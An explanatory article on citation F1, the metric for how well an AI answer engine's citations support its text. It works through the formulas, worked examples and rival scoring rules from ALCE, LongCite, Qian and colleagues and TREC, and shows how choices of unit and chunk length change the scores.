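# Citation F1: scoring how well AI answers are supported by the sources they cite

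## What citation F1 measures and where it came from

Citation F1 is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the citations in an AI-written answer support its text. It combines the share of the answer's statements that the citations fully support with the share of the citations that support the statement they are attached to. It applies to answer engines, which answer questions in their own words and attach citations, usually as numbered links to web pages. Perplexity, ChatGPT with web search and Google's AI Overviews all work roughly this way. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) introduced the score in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an audit of four engines which found that citations fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences.

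A citation at the end of a sentence doesn't guarantee that the linked page supports it. Liu and colleagues open with a three-sentence AI answer about the latest discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope. The first sentence, on what the telescope is for, has no citation. The second credits Webb with the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet that orbits another star) and with an image of the Pillars of Creation, and it has two citations. One leads to a NASA page about researchers who used Webb to confirm an exoplanet, which is not the same as photographing one. The other leads to a CNN page that covers the Pillars and so supports half of the sentence. The third sentence, on plans to study interstellar objects, cites a NASA page that fully supports it. Only one of the three sentences is fully supported by its citations, and a reader who knows little about telescopes would have to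 open the links to find out which.

That was early 2023, and the engines have changed a great deal since, but the problem remains. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran models from the same four companies on a fixed set of prompts. They used language models to check individual claims against sources. Only 30 to 46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Many of the others had support in a citation elsewhere in the answer, or in a page the engine had retrieved but not cited. Upwards of 15 to 20% had no support in any page the engine had cited or retrieved.

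Google's AI Overviews show the same gap. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a test by the AI company Oumi on short factual questions. About 91% of the overviews gave the right answer, but the cited sources supported only 67% of the individual claims. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, described the problem for readers in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times report: "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong, but these objections apply more to the 91% than to the 67%. Oumi also checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so the whole pages may support somewhat more than 67%.

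### Verifiability and the "according to" test

Citation F1 is meant to measure verifiability, which is how far a reader can check an answer's statements against the sources it cites. Liu and colleagues took the word from Wikipedia, where verifiability is a core content policy. Under that policy, readers must be able to check that information comes from a reliable, published source. Editors must provide an in-line citation for quotations, for contentious material about living people, and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge.

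Liu and colleagues' standard is stricter than Wikipedia's because it requires a source for every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic". They require this because a machine can get obvious things wrong and because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu called this "the bare minimum" for slowly building trust in such systems. Their standard is laxer about the sources themselves, since their rates don't measure whether a source is reliable, which Wikipedia also requires. A sentence fully supported by a careless blog counts as much as one fully supported by a textbook.

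The test for whether a source supports a statement comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Its framework is called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The formal definition also fixes the time at which the hearer interprets s, since the meaning of a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the date.

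The main example is also about Harrison. Suppose the source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968, but not his age. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out still passes, because a hearer can do a little arithmetic and reasonably affirm it according to the paragraph. But the hearer must work out what a sentence means in context before judging it. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until the hearer knows that "he" is Harrison and that the sentence refers to the time of the album's release. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators a similar instruction, using the example of the reply "Yes, it is wrong" to a question about exaggerating in letters of recommendation. Annotators were to interpret the reply as being about that topic before looking at any source.

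The test does not check whether a statement is true, so a statement that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source passes. Rashkin and colleagues chose this deliberately and left the quality of sources to other measures.

### Recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues first cut an answer into statements, which for them are sentences, and set aside the few that assert nothing about the world, such as a question back to the user. Each remaining statement has a set of citations, namely the markers that occur inside that sentence. The set can be empty. A human annotator then judges each citation:

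- **Full support:** the source bears out all of the information in the statement.
- **Partial support:** the source bears out some of it, and the rest is missing from the source or contradicts it.
- **No support:** the source bears out none of it.

Where a statement has several citations, the annotator also judges whether the sources taken together fully support it.

Citation recall, R, is the share of statements needing a source that their citations, taken together, fully support:

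R = (fully supported statements) / (statements that need a source)

Recall gives no credit for half a sentence. A statement with no citation fails automatically, however true it is.

Citation precision, P, is a share of citations and not of statements:

P = (Tfs + Tps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and Tfs is the number that fully support their statement. Tps is the number that partially support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together fully support it and none does so alone.

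Liu and colleagues illustrate the reason for this rule with the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels", which has one citation after "health" and another after "levels". The first source covers only cardiovascular health and the second only cholesterol. Neither supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count towards precision. An engine should not lose marks for combining two sources in one sentence. If a third cited source covered both benefits, the two partial citations would not count, because the reader could check the whole sentence in the third source. If the cholesterol source were missing, the cardiovascular citation would not count either, because part of the sentence would have no support.

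Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the telescope answer, one statement in three has full support, so recall (R) is 1/3. Of its three citations, only the last counts toward precision (P). The CNN page gives partial support, but it and the NASA page together don't cover the exoplanet image. P and F1 are therefore also 1/3.

Neither recall nor precision is much use alone, because each is easy to inflate. Liu and colleagues imagine an answer that cites every page on the Internet after every sentence. Its recall is high because some page supports nearly every sentence, but the reader is no better off. Its precision is very low because almost all of the citations are irrelevant. An answer of ten sentences could instead have a single citation, on a sentence copied from its source. Its precision would be 1.0, but its recall would be only 0.10 because the other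 nine sentences have no citation. An ordinary average of the two rates would be 0.55, a respectable score for an answer that readers mostly can't check. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower rate, and here it is 0.18.

### Three worked answers

Liu and colleagues illustrate the rules with three schematic answers of three statements each, and give the recall and precision for each answer. The F1 column is calculated from those values using the formula, and the letters are only for reference.

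| Answer | Citations on statement 1 | Citations on statement 2 | Citations on statement 3 | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | full, none, partial | full, none, none | full, partial | 3/3 | 3/8 | 0.55 |
| B | partial, partial | none | no citation | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| C | full, full, none | no citation | no citation | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |

("None" in the table means a citation that gives no support; "no citation" means the statement carries no marker.)

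In answer A, every statement has one citation that fully supports it, so recall is perfect. Of the eight citations, three give full support, three give none, and two give partial support but earn no credit because the same statement already has a fully supporting citation. Precision is 3/8, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.375 / 1.375, or about 0.55. A reader could verify all of answer A but would have to open several pages that do not help.

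In Answer B, the first statement cites two sources that each support part of it and together support all of it, as in the cycling sentence. Both citations count, but the useless one on the second statement does not, so precision is 2/3. Only one of the three statements is fully supported, so recall is 1/3. F1 is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 divided by the sum of precision and recall, which is 1, giving 0.44.

Answer C gets the same figures in a different way. All three of its citations are on the first statement, and the other two statements have none. Two of the citations are each sufficient by themselves, and the third is useless. The second sufficient citation still counts in full, although the reader doesn't need it. Under these rules, an unneeded citation lowers precision if it supports the statement only partly, but not if it supports it fully.

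B and C have the same recall, precision and F1, so the score cannot distinguish them, but a reader would have quite different experiences with them. To check B's first statement, the reader has to open two pages and combine what they say, while for C either of two pages is enough. B's second statement has a citation that doesn't support it, while C's second statement has no citation. Citation coverage, the share of statements that carry any citation, right or wrong, is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. Some readers would prefer B because it looks better sourced, and others would prefer C because they would rather see no citation than a false one.

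The partial-support rule affects both answers' scores. If every partial citation counted, answer A's precision would rise to 5/8 and its F1 to 0.77. If none did, answer B's precision and F1 would both be zero, although a reader can fully verify one of its three statements.

### How the score spread

The original score was slow to produce because it relied on human judgment. Liu and colleagues used 34 annotators, who needed about four minutes for each answer with citations and earned a dollar for it. In the same year, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) offered an automatic alternative in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, replaces the annotator with an entailment model, which decides whether one text implies another. ALCE's precision rule also differs somewhat from the original. Gao, Yen and colleagues reported recall and precision separately,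 but others soon combined them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LLatrieval*, computed a citation F1 from ALCE's two rates to measure an answer's verifiability, and *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same harmonic mean as a "holistic measure of citation quality".

In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) counted 28 papers from 2023 and 96 from 2024 on text generation with evidence, and found 300 evaluation metrics across the 134 papers they surveyed. *LongCite* (2024) extended automatic citation scoring to long documents with the benchmark LongBench-Cite.

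The formulas remain in use in 2026, but their inputs have changed. Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026), in *Wyvern*, compute recall and precision for AI-written reports on single claims instead of sentences, to avoid cases of partial support. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) computes citation F1 for each statement. It sets recall at 0.5 when the sources partly support the statement, and its precision requires only that a cited passage contain relevant information. A statement with one partially supporting citation therefore gets a recall of 0.5, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, whereas the 2023 rules would give it zero for both recall and precision.

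At least one recent paper uses the name for a different measure. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), on questions about European financial regulation, uses "Citation F1" for the overlap between the laws an answer cites and the laws in an official reference answer. It uses standard precision and recall, dividing the number of matches by the number of references in the answer and in the official list, respectively. The score doesn't depend on whether a cited law supports the sentence around it, so an answer that cites exactly the right articles but gets their content wrong would still score 1.

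## Choosing what counts as a statement and as a source

Recall and precision are both proportions, so they depend on what is counted. Before judging any sources, an evaluator has to decide how to split the answer into statements, which statements need a citation, and how much text one citation covers. These choices differ between papers that report citation F1, and any of them can change which model scores highest.

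### Sentences or claims

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement, even when it contains more than one claim. Their example is "Cats and dogs are common pets", with one citation after "cats" and another after "dogs". The sentence makes two claims, and a reader would check each against its own source. They chose sentences because they wanted a simple, reproducible unit and there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim. They also point out that it is often unclear how much of the text a citation covers. A marker that follows two claims may cover both or only the last.

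Splitting the sentence into claims can raise or lower the score. Suppose the page cited after "cats" is about dogs, and the page cited after "dogs" is about cats. The citations get a perfect score if the sentence is scored whole, because the two pages together support all of it. They score zero if it is split into two claims, because neither claim is supported by the page cited beside it. Now suppose the first page supports the claim about cats and the second is irrelevant. The whole sentence scores zero for recall, and also zero for precision, because a partly supporting citation doesn't count when the sentence as a whole is unsupported. If the sentence is split, half the claims and half the citations pass, so F1 is 0.5.

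Gao and colleagues also split answers at sentence boundaries in ALCE, except when a question calls for a list. If the question asks which films Gong Li has appeared in, each title in the answer counts as a statement with its own citations. If one title out of five has a bad citation, recall is 4/5, whereas the same list counted as one sentence would score zero. In *LongCite*, the model marks off its own statements as it writes. This avoids awkward splits, but it also lets the system under test determine how many statements it is scored on.

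*ALiiCE* (2024) presents an automatic way to split sentences into claims, with the citation markers as a guide. It uses a dependency tree, which is a diagram of a sentence's grammar in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. Take "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", with one citation after "glass" and two after "plastic". The method has four steps:

1. Remove the citation markers and build the tree.
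2. Attach each group of markers to the nearest word, preferably the one just before it. Here those words are "glass" and "plastic".
3. For each marked word, find where its branch of the tree meets the other marked word's branch. Cut off the other branch, or put the word's own branch in its place, and read off what remains. This gives "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic".
4. Have an entailment model check each claim against only the passages cited beside it.

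The markers alone determine where a sentence is split. A sentence stays whole if all of its markers are at the end or if it has a single marker in the middle, however many claims it contains.

The researchers tested this on answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-8B wrote from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The table gives results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, for answers with at least one mid-sentence citation. All figures are percentages, and the F1 columns are calculated from the other two.

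| Model and number of passages | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | ALCE F1 | ALiiCE recall | ALiiCE precision | ALiiCE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, five | 80.4 | 67.2 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-3.5, ten | 78.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4, five | 76.0 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 75.7 | 72.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, five | 60.3 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 64.3 | 60.4 |

Splitting lowered recall and raised precision in every row. Recall probably fell because a passage cited elsewhere in the sentence no longer counts as support for a claim, as in the example of the swapped pages. Precision rose partly because ALCE treats some citations as redundant when the sentence's other citations are enough to support it. In one answer, a passage cited for the first claim supported both claims, so ALCE gave no credit to the passage cited for the second, while ALiiCE credited both passages.

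Because the two rates move in opposite directions, much of the change doesn't show up in F1, which rises by less than two points for GPT-3.5 with five passages. By ALCE's count, GPT-3.5 does best on both rates with five passages, but by ALiiCE's count it does best with ten. Human annotators also ranked the ten-passage version first, but they were applying ALiiCE's definitions. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the program splits sentences competently, not that claims are the better unit.

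The grammar parser makes mistakes. For example, it turned part of a sentence about signs of fetal death into "include gas Deuel's halo sign", with a stray "gas". These mistakes hardly affect the score. After GPT-3.5 tidied up the claims, the entailment model's result changed for only 5 of 1,935 claims from ASQA and 32 of 3,923 from ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

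How much the choice of unit matters depends on where an engine puts its citations. The prompt in these tests asked for citations directly after the facts they support, but only 7.5 to 30% of the answers had any mid-sentence citations. If an engine puts every citation at the end of a sentence, ALiiCE treats each sentence as one claim. An evaluator who wants smaller units for such an engine has to split sentences by meaning, as Motetti and colleagues do. The evaluator should also publish the splitting instructions, because another splitter may produce a different list of claims.

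### Which statements need a citation

Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the external world, even one that is nearly impossible to check. Their guidelines for annotators give the example of a count of the breaths LeBron James took in February 2023. Questions, commands, hypothetical scenarios and statements about the speaker are exempt, so adding "I believe that" to "The moon landing was staged" removes the need for a citation. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a statement needed a source 94.6% of the time, compared with 82% on whether a citation supported it. The higher agreement was easier to reach because almost every sentence needs a source, and annotators who always said yes would also agree.

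ALCE counts every sentence as a statement. A pleasantry such as "I'm happy to help" has no citation, so it is scored as unsupported, but Gao and colleagues found such sentences rare enough to ignore.

*LongCite* is more lenient with statements that have no citation. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, to check whether each one is an opening, a transition, a summary, or reasoning from what the answer has already said. Statements of these kinds get full recall, and the rest get none.

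Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, also found ALCE's rule too strict. They wanted to exempt transitions and common knowledge, such as "Humans can walk but cannot fly", from needing citations. When a statement has no citation, they use an entailment model to check it against all the passages retrieved for the question. They exclude the statement if the passages don't support it, and count it as a failure if they do, because the system had a source and didn't cite it.

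The effect of these rules is easiest to see on a single answer. Imagine ten sentences of advice on heat pumps:

- Five sentences have one citation each, and it fully supports them.
- One sentence has a citation that gives it no support.
- The opening, "I'll cover costs first and then noise", has no citation.
- The closing sentence sums up the five supported ones and has no citation.
- One sentence without a citation states a fact that the retrieved pages contain.
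- One sentence without a citation is an invention, and nothing in the retrieved pages supports it.

Five of the six citations are good, so precision is 0.83 under every rule. Recall is another matter.

| Rule | Statements counted | Statements that pass | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Liu and colleagues | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Qian and colleagues | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
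| *LongCite* | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The answer is the same in every row, and so are the judgments about its six citations. Recall still varies by 20 points.

Qian and colleagues' rule also has the perverse effect of counting the true sentence that lacks a citation against the answer while leaving the invented one out of the count. If the engine added five more invented sentences without citations, recall would fall to 0.33 under ALCE's rule, 0.36 under Liu and colleagues' and 0.47 under *LongCite*'s, but stay at 0.63 under Qian and colleagues'. Their test can't distinguish common knowledge from fabrication, because the retrieved pages may contain neither.

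*LongCite*'s rule instead lets an answer raise its score with padding. Each signpost adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, so five more sentences like "I'll cover costs first" would raise recall from 0.70 to 0.80. GPT-4o also sees only the question and the answer, not the sources, when it decides whether a sentence is exempt from needing a citation. A closing sentence that sums up an invented claim could therefore get full marks.

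In practice, ALCE's rule and Qian and colleagues' rule have differed less than in the heat-pump answer. Qian and colleagues scored the same models under both rules on ASQA and ELI5, and recall was about 0.4 to 3.1 points higher under their own. That was still enough to reverse one comparison on ASQA, where the prompt included two worked examples. GLM-4-9B led Mistral-7B by 58.5 to 57.1 under ALCE's rule but trailed it by 59.9 to 60.1 under the new one. The two rules should differ more for engines that leave more sentences uncited.

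Some papers report more than one kind of recall. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) counts sentences without citations against overall recall, but excludes them from its separate recall scores for internal and external references. Those separate scores therefore don't reflect the uncited part of an answer. The heat-pump answer has a recall of 0.83 if only its cited sentences are counted, although four of its ten sentences have no citation.

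Liu and colleagues' rule seems the soundest of the four for measuring verifiability. It exempts sentences based on what they assert, so an engine can't raise its score by inventing things or adding signposts. ALCE's rule is a reasonable substitute when answers contain little small talk, and it requires no extra judgment.

### How much text a citation covers

Liu and colleagues checked statements against whole web pages. Gao and colleagues split their sources into 100-word passages, because short passages are easier for people to check and more of them fit into a model's limited input. *LongCite* numbers the sentences of a document and lets the model cite any span of consecutive sentences.

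A longer source unit makes high recall easier to achieve because it contains more text that could support the statement, but it can also inflate precision. Suppose a statement cites eight consecutive sentences, three of which are relevant and together fully support it. If each sentence is a separate citation, precision is 3/8. If the eight sentences form one chunk, and a cited chunk only has to contain something relevant, precision is 1. Recall is 1 in both cases, so F1 rises from 0.55 to 1 even though the cited text is identical.

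*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* measured how much chunk length matters for real models. Four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters (Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-70B and GPT-OSS-120B) answered 585 questions from *LongCite*'s benchmark. Each model received the complete source document, cut into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and cited chunks by number as it wrote. This produced 60,976 statements. Longer chunks normally mean more cited text, so the researchers grouped the statements by the total number of sentences they cited and compared chunk lengths only within each group.

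Among Llama-70B's statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 averaged 0.372 with single-sentence chunks and 0.667 with eight-sentence chunks. The statements with single-sentence chunks cited slightly more text, an average of 9.8 sentences against 8.0, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain the gap. These averages are imprecise because they rest on only four datasets, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.176 to 0.547 and 0.466 to 0.881). But in all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the best chunk length was longer than the shortest one available.

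The researchers explain that a single sentence is often not enough evidence. In their example, one sentence mentions a man called Alberic III, and a later one gives the relationship the answer depends on. The model cites only the sentence with the name, so the citation fails even though the answer is right. With longer chunks, one citation covers both sentences.

Chunk length also changed which model scored highest. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored 0.536 with two-sentence chunks, compared with 0.398 for Llama-70B and 0.393 for GPT-OSS-120B. With four-sentence chunks, Llama-8B scored 0.547, below Llama-70B at 0.677 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.694.

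The best chunk length depended on the task. In the same group of statements, Llama-70B did best with four-sentence chunks on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from separate places, and with 16-sentence chunks on summaries of government reports. The researchers then chose the best length for each dataset on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. This raised F1 by 16 to 30% over single-sentence chunks, depending on the model. Moving each model from single-sentence chunks to its best length for citations changed the correctness of its answers by between -2.3% and +4.4%. A developer could therefore report a much better F1 just by dividing the source differently, with answers about as correct as before.

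The researchers themselves raise an objection to these results, which is that their precision rule is lenient and counts a chunk as relevant if any of it is. A Llama-70B statement in the 8-to-15 group can cite only one eight-sentence chunk, so its precision is 1 if any of that chunk is relevant. With single-sentence chunks, models in this group cited about nine sentences per statement, and only 30 to 39% of those were relevant.

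The researchers reply that this problem does not affect recall, because the judge reads all the cited text together, however many pieces it comes in. If longer chunks only made the scoring easier, recall would not fall. Yet it peaked before the longest chunk length in 15 of the 16 combinations and dropped at the last step in 14. They add that a model could maximize precision at the single-sentence setting by citing only the most relevant sentence. Models instead cite several more sentences, which the researchers take as a sign that models find evidence by region and not by sentence.

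This reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that very long chunks have a real drawback, which explains why F1 eventually levels off or falls, but it doesn't show that the earlier rise reflects better citing. Llama-70B's recall in the 8-to-15 group was highest with two-sentence chunks, so the further rise in F1 up to eight sentences came from precision, which is the rate in dispute. In 9 of the 16 combinations, recall was highest with chunks of one or two sentences, while F1 was highest with chunks of four or more.

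The experiments also don't settle which length is best for a reader. Nine scattered sentences, most of them irrelevant, make checking difficult, and so does a long block with one useful line. When the researchers annotated 200 statements, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and with 16 sentences or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part. This was their impression, and they didn't time anyone. Work on pinpoint citations continues. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), for example, models cite both a document and the exact snippet that supports the claim.

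### Citing the whole document

A model that can choose how much text to cite can get a perfect F1 by attaching the entire source document, as one citation, to every statement. If the document supports the whole answer, recall is 1. Every citation contains something relevant, so precision is also 1. But the reader learns only that the evidence is somewhere in the document.

Precision normally penalizes citing too much, because each irrelevant page counts as a separate bad citation. A single citation that covers everything avoids this penalty because it counts as one good citation.

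For this reason, *LongCite* also reports citation length, the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the cited snippets. Shorter citations give the reader less text to search. GPT-4o had an F1 of 65.6 and a citation length of 220 tokens, or about six sentences. LongCite-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained to cite, had an F1 of 72.0 and a citation length of 85 tokens. It did better on both measures, so the comparison is easy to interpret.

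Comparing two models is harder when one has the higher F1 and the other has the shorter citations. On summaries of government reports, the commercial model GLM-4 had an F1 of 87.1 with citations of 188 tokens, while LongCite-9B had 68.2 with citations of 86. The researchers attribute the gap to the "unfair advantages" of longer citations. That explanation favors their own model, though the way F1 is calculated does favor long chunks. The two lengths aren't enough to determine how much of the 19-point gap this effect explains. Because the F1 formula doesn't include citation length, a ranking that reports only F1 gives readers no way to check for this advantage.

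A benchmark can also prevent the problem by fixing the length of the passages a model can cite. ALCE uses 100-word passages and allows at most three citations per statement, so a model can't cite a whole book. *Citation Failure* (2025) counts only the first few citations, so adding more doesn't raise a model's score. Capping the number of citations works only if each cited passage is short, because a model that can cite a whole document needs only one citation to cover a statement.

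## Scoring recall and precision under the rival rules

Two evaluators can agree on an answer's statements, its citations, and how much of each statement each source supports, and still report very different scores. This can happen when they use different rules for citations that support only part of a statement or repeat what another citation already shows. The human rule of 2023 and the three automatic rules below all treat these citations differently.

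An imaginary answer about a museum contains both kinds:

| Statement | What its citations support |
|---|---|
| 1. The museum is in the old customs house. | Citation 1: all of it |
| 2. It opened in 1974 and charges no entry fee. | Citations 2 and 3: the year only. Citation 4: the free entry only |
| 3. It closes on Mondays and in January. | Citation 5: all of it. Citation 6: Mondays only |
| 4. It holds 4,000 clocks, most of them French. | Citation 7: the number only |
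| 5. Next, some advice on getting there. | No citation |

### The 2023 human rule

Liu and colleagues' rule excludes statement 5 because it makes no claim about the world. Statements 1, 2 and 3 have full support and statement 4 doesn't, so recall is 3/4. Citations 1 and 5 count towards precision because each gives full support alone. Citations 2, 3 and 4 count because together they fully support statement 2 and none does so alone. Precision is therefore 5/7.

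Citation 6 scores 0 because citation 5 supports the statement on its own. Citation 7 scores 0 because half of statement 4 has no support. F1 is 2 × 0.750 × 0.714 / (0.750 + 0.714), or 0.73.

### ALCE

Gao and colleagues needed a rule that an entailment model could apply. Their model answers only yes or no, so φ(source, statement) below is either 1 or 0. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep every sentence, including transitions.
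2. Join all the passages cited for a statement and run the model on the joined text. The statement scores φ, or 0 if it has no citation. Recall is the average over statements.
3. Give 0 to every citation on a statement that scored 0.
4. On the remaining statements, give 0 to each "irrelevant" citation and 1 to each of the others. Precision is the average over citations.

A citation c on a statement s is irrelevant if and only if it fails to support the statement alone and the other citations support it without c:

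φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(all the other citations on s, s) = 1

Step 3 is needed because the test doesn't work for unsupported statements. If the citations together don't support a statement, they still won't after one is removed, so the second condition would never hold and even a completely off-topic page would pass.

In the museum answer, statements 1, 2 and 3 score 1 and the other two score 0, so recall is 3/5. Citations 1 and 5 pass because each supports its statement alone. Citation 4 passes because statement 2's claim of free entry is unsupported without it. Citations 2 and 3 each fail because the other one, together with citation 4, is enough. Citation 6 fails because citation 5 is enough without it, and citation 7 fails at step 3. Precision is 3/7, and F1 is 2 × 0.600 × 0.429 / (0.600 + 0.429), or 0.50.

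ALCE treats citations 2 and 3 oddly. The answer can drop either one, but dropping both would leave the year 1974 unsupported. If the answer also cited a second page on free entry, all four citations on statement 2 would count as irrelevant, and the sentence would have a precision of zero even though two pages support each part of it. Yet two pages that each support a whole sentence both earn full credit, so ALCE penalizes redundant citations only when each supports just part of a statement.

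Gao and colleagues didn't intend this. They wanted to catch irrelevant citations without requiring the smallest possible set, and they concede in their appendix that the test "will falsely penalize" some citations that give partial support. They preferred the human rule for such cases but had no model that could apply it. They tried asking ChatGPT to recognize partial support, with poor results.

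The people who checked ALCE's scores used a more generous rule, accepting any citation that gave full or partial support as long as the statement had full support overall. That rule would credit six of the museum answer's seven citations and raise its F1 from 0.50 to 0.71. In the check, human and automatic precision were never more than 2.2 points apart across three systems and two datasets. This small gap understates how often people and ALCE disagreed about individual citations, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out in an average. People agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's "irrelevant" verdicts, and ALCE missed about a quarter of the citations that people rejected.

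### Half credit and lenient precision

*LongCite* replaced the entailment model with GPT-4o, which can recognize partial support, and loosened both rates:

1. If a statement has citations, join the cited text and have GPT-4o judge it. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0.
2. If a statement has no citation, score it 1 if it is a transition or another sentence that needs none, and 0 otherwise.
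3. Average these scores over statements to get recall.
4. Give each citation 1 if it supports at least some key point of its statement, and 0 otherwise. Average over citations to get precision.

Recall for the museum answer is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 5, or 0.90. Every citation supports something, so precision is 7/7. F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 1 / 1.90, or 0.95.

*DR Tulu* (2025) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) later used this kind of scoring as part of the reward for training models to write long research reports. Both score recall in much the same way as *LongCite*, but they judge precision once per claim, on the cited snippets as a group, so citing an off-topic page alongside a good one may not lower precision. *DEEPRUBRIC* also gives a claim with no citations a precision of 1, because such a claim has no irrelevant citations.

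### Credit for overlapping citations

Qian and colleagues kept ALCE's entailment model but objected to its treatment of cases like citations 2 and 3. Their recall is the same as ALCE's, except that it leaves out an uncited statement if the retrieved passages don't support it. For precision, a citation c counts if it passes either of two tests:

- It supports the statement alone: φ(c, s) = 1.
- Some group G of the statement's other citations fails to support it, but succeeds once c joins: φ(G, s) = 0 and φ(G with c, s) = 1.

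Citation 2 now counts because citation 4 fails alone but succeeds with citation 2. Citation 3 counts for the same reason, and citation 4 counts because it adds the support that citation 2 lacks. Citation 6 still fails because the only citation alongside it is citation 5, which is sufficient alone. Citation 7 also fails because it has no other citation alongside it. Precision is 5/7, recall is 3/4 with the transition excluded, and F1 is 0.73.

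Implementers of this rule should follow the paper's prose rather than its printed formula, which omits the condition that G must fail to support the statement without c. Read literally, the formula would credit citation 6, or even an unrelated page, because citation 5 plus anything still supports statement 3. Crediting citation 6 would by itself raise F1 to 0.80.

Qian and colleagues' rule can also require many more runs of the entailment model than ALCE. With three citations on a statement, checking every possible group takes at most seven runs, the same as ALCE. With 20 citations, ALCE takes at most 41 runs, while checking every group could take more than a million.

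The table shows which citations earn credit under each rule.

| | Human rule | ALCE | *LongCite* | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation 1 (full) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Citation 2 (half, repeated) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Citation 3 (half, repeated) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Citation 4 (other half) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Citation 5 (full) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Citation 6 (partial, beside a full one) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
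| Citation 7 (partial, alone) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 5/7 | 3/7 | 7/7 | 5/7 |
| Recall | 3/4 | 3/5 | 4.5/5 | 3/4 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The human rule and Qian and colleagues' rule give the same score here but can differ. Suppose a statement has one citation that supports all of it and two more that each support a different half. The human rule credits only the full citation, for a precision of 1/3. Qian and colleagues credit all three, because the two partial citations together support the whole statement.

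### What partial support is worth

Citation 7 lets a reader check that the museum has 4,000 clocks, but not that most are French. An engine that wanted a better score could simply delete it. The reader would then have nothing to check statement 4 against, but F1 would rise under three of the four rules:

| Rule | F1 with citation 7 | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Human rule | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ALCE | 0.50 | 0.55 |
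| Qian and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| *LongCite* | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The large rise under Qian and colleagues' rule assumes that no retrieved passage supports the claim about French clocks. Statement 4 is then left out of the recall calculation, as an invented sentence would be. If the retrieved passages support the whole statement, it stays in and F1 is 0.79.

Half credit removes this incentive in the museum answer. TREC, an annual exercise in which research groups run their systems on the same tasks, uses half credit in its track for systems that search and then write. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that gives 1 point for full support and 0.5 for partial support in both precision and recall. To save money, the judges looked at only the first citation on each sentence. The museum answer would get a precision of 3/4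 and a recall of 3/5, with a harmonic mean of 0.67. Deleting citation 7 would lower the mean to 0.63. When every sentence has a citation, precision and recall are identical under this scheme, so combining them adds no information.

The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) uses the same two weighted rates, and participants plan with such rules in mind. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a participant's report from the following year's track, notes that removing a bad citation can raise precision without affecting recall, but that a sentence left with no citations scores zero for recall.

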